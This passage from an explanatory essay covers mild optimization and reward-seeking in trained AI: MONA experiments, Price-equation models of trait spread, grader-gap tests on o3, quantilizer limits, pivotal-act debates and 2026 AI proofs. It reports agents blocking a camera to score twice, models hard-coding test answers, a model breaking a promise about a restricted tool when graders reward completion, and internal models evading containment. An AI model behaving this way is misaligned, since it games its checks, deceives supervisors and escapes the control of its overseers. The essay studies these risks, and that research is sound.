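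The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the round when it detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzed the released data from runs with a neural network. The ordinary agent ended up exploiting the camera 91.5% of the time and doing the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never exploited the camera and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the habit, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit.

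The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence those decisions through the summary's tone, and nationality affected them again.

A MONA agent still maximizes within each step, so it isn't mild there. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. It also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may be hard with a system far more capable than people. Removing an incentive from training also doesn't guarantee good behavior, since a model may pursue exploits for reasons that didn't come from that training.

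Adjusting how far ahead an agent looks is also an imperfect way to control its optimization. Looking further ahead usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to find exploits, but not always. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

A MONA agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder. A MONA agent can still surpass people. If the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. But Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, whose exploits developers could still detect and patch.

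In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a perfect solution to the task, which no overseer of a real task would have. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples to tell intended behavior from exploits. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent has little opportunity to cheat when it fails at nearly everything. The result comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. A full-length run would show whether an agent with learned approval eventually masters the task or goes back to blocking the camera.

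## Are trained models maximizers at all?

A quantilizer explicitly scores its options and then favors the best ones to a set degree, but a language model need not do either. Its developers train a network, and the resulting program may or may not contain something that works like a goal. The original problem was about agents that rank plans by a written objective, so it has to be restated for trained models.

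Reinforcement learning raises the probability of attempts that a grader scores highly. The training algorithm needs those scores, but the model may never receive them as input.

Suppose developers train the car painter this way, using a camera that awards a point when it detects pink. Three quite different painters could all get the maximum score in training.

| What the painter has learned | Given a car that is already pink | Given a pink lamp that would fool the camera |
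|---|---|---|
| A habit of brushing on two coats | Brushes on two more | Ignores the lamp |
| To make cars pink | Leaves the car alone, or keeps checking it | Ignores the lamp |
| To earn the camera's point | Makes sure the camera can see the car | Uses the lamp if that is easier |

Optimization pressure can therefore come from training or from the trained model itself. Training selects among behaviors, and it can favor ones that exploit a grader's mistakes even if the model has no goals, as in the overoptimization experiments. The model adds pressure if it has learned to search for ways to achieve a goal. The painter with the habit does no searching, but training could still have given it a bad habit, such as using a toxic paint that looks especially pink on camera. A KL penalty or early stopping limits how far training moves the model, but doesn't directly limit how hard the finished model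 pursues a goal it has learned.

Maier and colleagues point out that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because the network can't represent every function, the data is finite, and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution. They don't find this reassuring, since it adds another gap between what developers intend and what the system does. But a gap alone doesn't make a system extreme. An image classifier that has learned to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them will get some pictures wrong without pushing anything to its limit.

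### Reward as an influence on the model

The best-known argument that trained models won't aim at reward is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would rather have the reward than the pizza. Turner argued that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that it produces such agents, and he didn't expect it to produce them in practice.

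On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If the painter earned its points by looking for unpainted metal and covering it, training strengthens those steps, which need not include any representation of the camera's score. Similarly, people come to value their friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

Much of what people call reward hacking fits this view. A model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but the score itself may not be its goal. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits to see whether it would go on to edit its own reward function, and it almost never did in about 33,000 trials.

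Turner has since dropped one of his arguments, that a system couldn't come to value reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about how AI systems behave shapes a model's own dispositions, and that later training weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

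A note added in 2023 restricts his argument to "model-free" methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a planner that predicts rewards. Critics replied that the restriction doesn't help much, because a model-free method can produce a network that has learned to plan.

There is some evidence that networks can learn to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity associated with those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. But look-ahead is more useful in chess than in most tasks, and Leela's network learned partly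 from the results of an explicit search program. Finding a few moves of look-ahead in this network is therefore only weak evidence that language models perform open-ended search.

### How a trait spreads during training

The opposing argument is that training makes any pattern of thought more common if it correlates with high reward. Thinking about the grader is an obvious candidate, because a model that correctly works out what the grader checks will usually score well.

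The Price equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, makes this precise. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average level = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more. The formula assumes that each round makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, which is simpler than what real training algorithms do.

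Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and these receive an average reward of 0.8 while the rest receive 0.6. The covariance between including this reasoning and reward is 0.018. Dividing that by the overall average reward of 0.62 gives an increase of about 0.029, so the share of attempts that include the reasoning rises to 12.9% after one round. If both averages stay the same, the share reaches 66% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. If none of the initial attempts had included this reasoning, the share would have stayed at zero.

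*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on the training of small language models and in simulations. In one simulation, reward depended on an action's quality, and a trait was merely correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The equation closely matched these changes. A trait that none of the actions displayed could not change. So a disposition can become common without contributing to the score, and the dispositions available to reinforcement learning depend on what the model picked up beforehand.

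This still doesn't explain why reasoning about reward should beat a set of good habits. The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that the answer lies in the variety of training tasks. In the model, each attempt uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a skill specific to the task. Both can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the system uses it. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it improves much faster than the specific skill, or if it starts out more effective and the skill doesn't catch up too quickly.

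When a system trains on many tasks, what it learns on one can carry over to others. A trick for sorting lists is little use for summarizing loan applications, but working out what a grader rewards may help with both. In the simulations, a model that hardly ever reasons about reward at first can still end up doing it most of the time if the training is varied enough. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

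The result assumes that reward-seeking is an advantage on average and that it carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. Commenters on the post questioned these assumptions and what the result means. One wanted the model to include the drawbacks of reward-seeking, since reasoning about the grader might not be worth learning if the system needs the specific skill anyway. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. This objection is strong, because varied training should favor every broadly useful skill, including plain competence.

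*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops this line of thought into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers could act on the cause instead of the symptom. Arguments about why traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and these measurements give researchers a common way to compare and test them. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework's account on several training setups and models.

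### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in code while users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured

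grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it,

where the style is the one that graders reward in the first copy's documents. Both sets of documents mention both styles, so a model that simply writes whatever it has read about should show no gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over three style choices and 14 coding evaluations, grew during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, the gap changed comparatively little.

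In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

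The late version is more honest than the earlier one when it has learned that honesty is rewarded, so a developer who tested only under that condition would see an improvement.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, checks the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit rewards. For one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap rose from 33 points to 86 after that training. The gap changed much less for a weaker exploiter based on Kimi K2.5. In another case, a late version of o3 had to produce a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. This comes close to Turner's definition because the model gave up the task for the reward, but it is a single chosen example, and the model did not try to tamper with the grader.

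The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the result. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

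### Seeking reward and going to extremes

Whether a model seeks reward and whether it optimizes hard are separate questions. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines an AI that developers train to improve someone's health, with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The AI might not care about the reward signal at all and still force the person to exercise forever, because it learned to pursue those measurements themselves. Turner's argument, even if right, doesn't rule this out.

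Conversely, a reward-seeker might be fairly easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that if a model has an unintended desire for something like a high score, developers could often just grant it, leaving the model less to gain from working against them. This helps if the desire has a natural limit. But a model that instead maximizes the *probability* of getting its score can, like the car painter, always make success slightly more certain.

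Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several related motives that training could favor, and that these motives carry different risks. It is hard to tell which of them explains the behavior of current models, which write test answers into their programs, train on test data, and play down problems in their work. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like an effort to perform well in training and evaluation.

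Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested for extremes more directly in 2025, with a set of benchmarks called BioBlue. They gave language models tasks in which more is not always better, such as keeping a body supplied with water, where both too much and too little do harm. The models had to keep such quantities in balance over many steps. They succeeded to the end in some runs, but in others they did well for a while and then drifted into runaway maximizing, ignoring the targets and often attending to only one of the quantities.

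The instructions in these tests asked for balance, so a badly written objective can't explain the failures. The models may have failed because language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, including their own recent actions. A model that has raised a quantity several times in a row may raise it again just because it did so before. A system that fails this way isn't searching for better plans, so limiting its search wouldn't help.

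### Asking for restraint in words

Developers now also write plain-language descriptions of the restraint they want and train models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for restraint in using power and special caution about destructive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to stay within an agreed scope, control side effects, and not adopt aims of their own such as self-preservation or accumulating computing resources. These requests cover much of what MIRI's researchers wanted from task-directed AI, but they don't include a measure of how hard a model may optimize, so the model has to judge what counts as too much.

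Training of this general kind can carry over to new situations. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen traits such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. The resulting model did better than a model trained with the same amount of computing but without these scenarios on over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks, including some in areas outside the training. The gains persisted when people tried to undermine them.

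Those benchmarks measure good behavior broadly, and a model can accept correction while still overdoing its task. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeking model that recognizes an evaluation can score well by giving the answer it expects the grader to want. Training against bad behavior may then teach the model which situations are graded without changing its disposition. They cite an earlier study in which safety training carried over significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

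### What remains of the original requirements

Several of the requirements for a mild optimizer still apply when a system has learned dispositions instead of a written objective. Developers can still measure whether the system gets the job done and whether it looks for loopholes. The requirement that the decision rule work with limited computing power is no longer hard to meet, since a computer can run any policy that developers can train.

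The ban on creating harder optimizers has become more concrete, because a coding agent can now write a training script or start other agents, and people can check whether it did. It is harder to give trained models an adjustable degree of mildness. Developers can change an instruction or an effort setting, but unlike a quantilizer's parameter q, neither has a known relation to how extreme the model's plans are.

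Reflective stability originally meant that an agent wouldn't approve of replacing its mild way of choosing with one that optimizes harder. For a trained model, further training is the more immediate threat to mildness. Suppose 99% of a model's attempts stop at a good-enough answer and score 0.95, while the other 1% keep going and score 0.97. Under the simple version of the Price equation, half of the attempts will keep going after about 220 rounds of training, even though the model never decided to change. Mildness would last only if the grader scored stopping at least as highly as keeping going. Developers would also have to keep testing for mildness as training continued and the model became more capable.

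## Can hard and valuable tasks be done without dangerous amounts of optimization?

A mild system is only worth building if it can do something that matters, and the limits that make it safe may also make it useless. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* treats this as an open problem and illustrates it with an AI that only proves theorems. People give this AI, the "Provability Oracle", a mathematical statement. It writes a proof in a formal language, and a simple program checks the proof in isolation. The AI doesn't know the checker's exact code. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then deletes the proof, so people see only a single digit.

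This leaves the AI very little room to do harm. If the AI can't fool the checker, people can trust a 1 without trusting the AI. But nobody had a plan for averting a catastrophe using only the knowledge of which theorems are provable. Agreeing to build only Provability Oracles wouldn't help either, because some group would eventually build a less limited system, and the Oracle has no obvious way to prevent that.

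Arbital asks for a task that a limited AI could do and that would make real progress on this larger problem. Success might be so easy to define that the objective has few loopholes, though people would still need a reliable way to keep the AI's impact low. Or known algorithms might be enough, so the AI wouldn't have to improve itself. Or the AI's options might be restricted enough for people to anticipate the kinds of things it might do, but still include a solution people couldn't find alone.

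### How small q has to be

A quantilizer's expected hidden harm can be up to 1/q times that of its base distribution, so harder tasks, which need a smaller q, raise the limit on harm. Suppose a human researcher trying to cure a certain disease would find a working plan once in 10¹² tries. A quantilizer that uses this researcher's plans as its base distribution would need a q near 10⁻¹², or about 40 bits of selection, to find a working plan reliably. Its expected hidden harm could then be up to a trillion times the researcher's.

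If one human plan in a million leads to disaster, that cap is a million disasters per plan, which guarantees nothing. To keep the chance of disaster below 1%, the human rate would have to be below 1 in 10¹⁴. Designers would need to see about 300 trillion plans without a disaster to be 95% confident of that. Marklund and colleagues' "Goldilocks" theorem doesn't help, since it shows that some amount of optimization is better than none, but not that this amount will cure anything.

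The calculation can be too pessimistic, because a quantilizer only picks plans with high scores, and most human disasters don't look like cures. Suppose one in 10¹⁵ human plans is a disguised disaster, meaning a disaster that scores as well as a real cure. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻¹² would then pick one at most once in 1,000 times. An easy task with the same ratio of disguised disasters to working plans would be just as risky. Hard tasks are a problem for quantilizers because working plans get rarer as the task gets harder, while disguised disasters need not get rarer at the same rate.

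The figure of one in 10¹² also depends on who attempts the task. As with the coffee-making robot, designers can improve the base distribution instead of lowering q, for example by copying the best researchers and running the copies faster or in greater numbers. This works for tasks that experts can already do, but not for ones that no expert is close to solving.

The biggest exception is a task that splits into easier steps. Suppose the cure takes 12 steps and a researcher gets each one right one time in ten, so the chance of getting them all right is 10⁻¹². If somebody can tell after each step whether it worked, a 0.1-quantilizer can choose each step separately. Suppose also that each step, when chosen by a human, has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster by itself.

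| | Choosing a whole plan | Choosing 12 steps separately |
|---|---|---|
| q | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 for each step |
| Human attempts needed to find a success, on average | 10¹² plans | 120 steps |
| Limit on the chance of a disaster caused by a single step | None | About 1 in 8,300 |
| Limit on harm that takes a particular combination of all 12 steps | 10¹² times the human level | 10¹² times the human level |

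Splitting the task makes it far easier and nearly removes the danger from single steps. But it doesn't improve the limit on harm from a combination of steps, as when the share trader's ordinary sales add up to a crash. It also requires someone or something that can judge whether each step is good before the later ones are taken. Tests can often do this for software, but it is much less clear how anyone would judge an early step in a plan to change the course of AI development.

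### Can a weak system protect anyone?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky argues that the most important task has no easy version. He calls this task a "pivotal act", which means using an AI to do something that prevents everyone else from building one that destroys the world.

1. Chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms spreads, so two years after the leading group could destroy the world with AI, five other groups could too.
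2. If the leading group restrains only its own system, one of the others will sooner or later run a system without restraints.
3. The leading group therefore has to stop the others. People can't do this unaided, or they could do it now.
4. An AI that can do what people couldn't work out how to do isn't safe because of weakness. It could kill everyone, and only its design prevents it from doing so, much as a nuclear reactor needs working controls to keep it from melting down.

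Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop a rival company from building a dangerous one. His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take.

The third step is the weakest. People can't do some tasks because nobody knows how, and others because they take more skilled labor than anyone can afford. A mild AI might help with the second kind. For example, it could repair the security flaws in millions of programs or check records of chip sales for an international agreement. None of its individual decisions would need to be better than a good professional's.

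Yudkowsky would probably answer that such work wouldn't stop a determined rival in time. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that even if all the powerful groups held back, this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. His answer therefore depends on a forecast about politics as well as a claim about optimization. If governments could enforce a halt, the work left for AI might require little enough optimization that a limited system could do it.

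### Proving theorems and doing science

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated these questions with Yudkowsky in a long online conversation moderated by Soares. Ngo thought AI systems could become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

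Yudkowsky imagined a "shallow mind" that might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about the prime factors of whole numbers, by memorizing a huge number of proof patterns and searching very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as well as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but said he would switch to this research at once if a machine-readable proof could somehow save the world.

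Ngo suggested that the AI could instead make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He regarded this as an especially hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky doubted that it resembled theorem-proving at all, and the two of them identified several ways in which science is more dangerous:

- People have to understand and judge a scientific answer, while a program can check a proof.
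- The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model that world.
- It may have to design experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects.

An AI that only analyzed data from a particle collider, without building or running the collider, would avoid the last of these. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be safer than ordinary science, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that required only this kind of analysis.

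Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed most about whether abilities can be separated. Yudkowsky used the analogy of training a system to drive red cars. He thought developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but couldn't make it very good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones. Ngo thought an AI could have only a limited ability to reason about its effects on the world, depending on its training. If it trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days, it might be excellent at those but lose track of what it was doing after a week.

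Yudkowsky considered such limits sensible but unreliable. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, went on to handle about 4,000. He also thought people would overestimate how separable two skills are when they don't know what the skills have in common. Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead people to wrongly lump separate skills together.

Ngo points out in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that several "grand challenges" in AI, including chess, were solved by systems far less general than people had expected. This gives his position some support, but those tasks had fixed rules and a clear winner, and the disagreement was mostly about tasks with neither.

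### Does finishing a long task require wanting things?

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) gives a reason why the ability to complete long tasks might be hard to separate from wanting things. Long projects meet unexpected obstacles. A system that drifts toward a new aim at every obstacle won't finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviorist sense, which makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might say it of a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

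Second, he claims that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, but people invented birth control. A system that pursues the wrong target and has learned to get around obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Simple arithmetic supports the first claim. If a project has 1,000 points where something can go wrong, and the agent recovers 99% of the time at each one, it will finish only about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish 95% of the time, it has to recover from 99.995% of its problems. Training on long projects would therefore strongly favor persistence.

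Persistence doesn't have to be extreme, however. Suppose an ordinary human response to an obstacle works 90% of the time, and the agent can try up to five times. If the attempts are independent, it will fail to get past an obstacle only once in 100,000 times and will finish the whole project 99% of the time. It will make about 1.1 attempts per obstacle on average, each something a person might do. This kind of persistence is quite mild, as long as a failed attempt does no lasting damage. It becomes dangerous if the agent treats an operator who wants it to stop as another obstacle to get past, like a jammed printer.

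A critical review of the essay gives several reasons why long-horizon ability needn't lead to disaster. An agent could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first whenever the two conflict. It could be persistent in a way that never makes turning against its operators look attractive. Or people could avoid building fully autonomous agents and stay involved in the work.

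Some commenters also thought Soares had overstated the link. One accepted the argument for planning, where unexpected obstacles keep arising, but not for design. Another pointed out that people could redirect the AI, as a manager with long-term plans redirects an employee who thinks only about the current job. A third replied that an AI that wanted only what its users told it to want would be very safe but would still count as wanting things. If so, Soares's first claim is compatible with a harmless system, and the argument for danger depends on his second claim, that the target is likely to be wrong.

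### Dividing the work into services

The engineer Eric Drexler describes the most developed alternative to a single powerful agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his alternative, superhuman ability comes from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. One of his examples is a translation service that could be far better than any human translator and draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world, but whose task would still be only to translate. Other services would help people develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything.

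Drexler doesn't think these services need to be mild. He argues that strong optimization is itself a strong constraint, because a system optimized hard for one bounded task, with limited time and computing, has little room for anything the task doesn't need. This is nearly the opposite of the usual case for mildness, and his argument holds only if the developers' objective captures the task well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender also had a bounded task, but strong optimization drove everything its objective left out to the minimum.

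Drexler addresses a version of this problem in AI advisers. If developers reward an adviser for outcomes, it can gain by manipulating its client's decisions. Drexler suggests judging the advice by the results expected if the client takes a given action, so that the adviser gains nothing by influencing which action the client takes. For instance, a painting adviser would get the same credit for an accurate forecast about two coats of paint whether or not the client used two coats. Drexler concedes that competition could still favor systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

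Larger projects would also consist of bounded tasks. To design a machine, one service might propose layouts, another predict how each would perform and a third estimate the costs, with people choosing among the results. Drexler argues that this oversight adds value and is not just a burden, since a design is supposed to serve the people who ordered it. His proposal resembles the 12-step cure in that people judge the steps, and it has the same weakness if the harm comes from how the steps combine.

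Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because building only services doesn't stop anyone else from building an agent. Drexler accepts that services could make dangerous agents easier to develop and could empower bad actors. He expects a world with superhuman services to be better prepared for such agents, but says the services would reduce, not solve, the problem of controlling them.

Soares's argument raises a different difficulty, which is that somebody has to notice when the parts of a project don't fit together and change the plan. If people do this, they limit the project's speed, but if an AI does it, that AI is the persistent agent that the services were supposed to replace. Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, but he also says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior in a system of services need more study.

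### What the proofs of 2026 show

Mathematics has since provided a test of how much AI can do in a closed domain. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI put the whole result into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) says they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

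AI can do work in mathematics that people had failed to do for generations, and the searches it uses don't have to be mild. This supports the view that danger depends on what a system searches over, not on how hard it searches. A search through possible proofs ends with a valid proof or with nothing useful. Even under extreme optimization, a proof that the checker accepts (the proxy) is almost always valid (the goal), whereas a search through possible actions has no such checker.

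The exceptions are bugs in the checker. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in Lean's core have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to "prove" something false. He saw no sign of this happening. When he wrote, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, although people had retracted several without one.

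The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the 17 million lines of code within about a day. They put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several checkers, including independent ones written in different programming languages. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a further check of all 175,187 files, in which a second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

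A false proof would have had to get past all of these programs. In Arbital's design, the AI doesn't know the checker's code, which makes the checker harder to exploit. Lean's code is public, so the protection comes from having many different checkers.

Arbital's design would also have kept the proof from reaching the outside world. The Provability Oracle's proofs never leave the sandbox, but Alpöge published his, and dozens of people compiled it on their own machines. Lean files can run other programs as they compile, so an AI can act through a proof. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an AI could be safe because it only solves intellectual problems, since every output has effects in the world. Nobody has reported any harm from the Riemann proof, but checking that a proof is valid doesn't show that it is safe to run.

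People also played a smaller part than we would expect from Drexler's model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, but most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Splitting the problem into steps under expert supervision was useful in Alpöge's work but mostly unnecessary for OpenAI's results.

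The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide to the main case, but the draft from November 22 still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. People can trust a mathematical proof they don't understand because a program can check each step, but no program can do the same for a plan to cure a disease or run a company. To approve the steps of such a plan, people have to understand them well enough to see what could go wrong.

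The proofs don't settle the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky about separating abilities, either. Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and carries out tasks, so it is neither the shallow theorem-prover Yudkowsky imagined nor Ngo's mind that understands mathematics and little else. Although a surprisingly narrow system was enough to master chess, the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis was broad. A narrower one might have proved it too, but the result is no evidence of that.

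Arbital's dilemma also remains. Mathematics turned out to be a restricted domain with solutions that people hadn't found, but nobody has used a theorem to stop a rival from building a dangerous AI. Proofs could do more practical good in software. An AI could rewrite a program that controls a power grid and prove that the new version is free of a certain kind of security flaw. The formal requirement then becomes the proxy, and a proof that the program meets it does not rule out harms that the requirement leaves out.

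### Capable models that are hard to contain

The year's other evidence is less encouraging. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November article on the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were far more capable than any public one and had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests.

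Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, even skeptical computer scientists would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems. He had seen both by September 2026.

This fits Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars, since the ability to prove theorems and the ability to evade controls appeared together. But developers also train these models to write code and act as agents. The two abilities could have appeared together because companies wanted one model to do both kinds of work, not because either ability leads to the other. The Axios report also relies on employees' accounts, not published tests.

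It is stronger evidence about what companies choose to build. Drexler argued that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value over a collection of services, yet the leading companies have put much of their effort into general models that can act as agents. According to Mills, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger ones. The narrower products would look like Drexler's services to customers, but the company would still be running an equally capable model behind them, and the difficulties that the sources described arose in internal tests.
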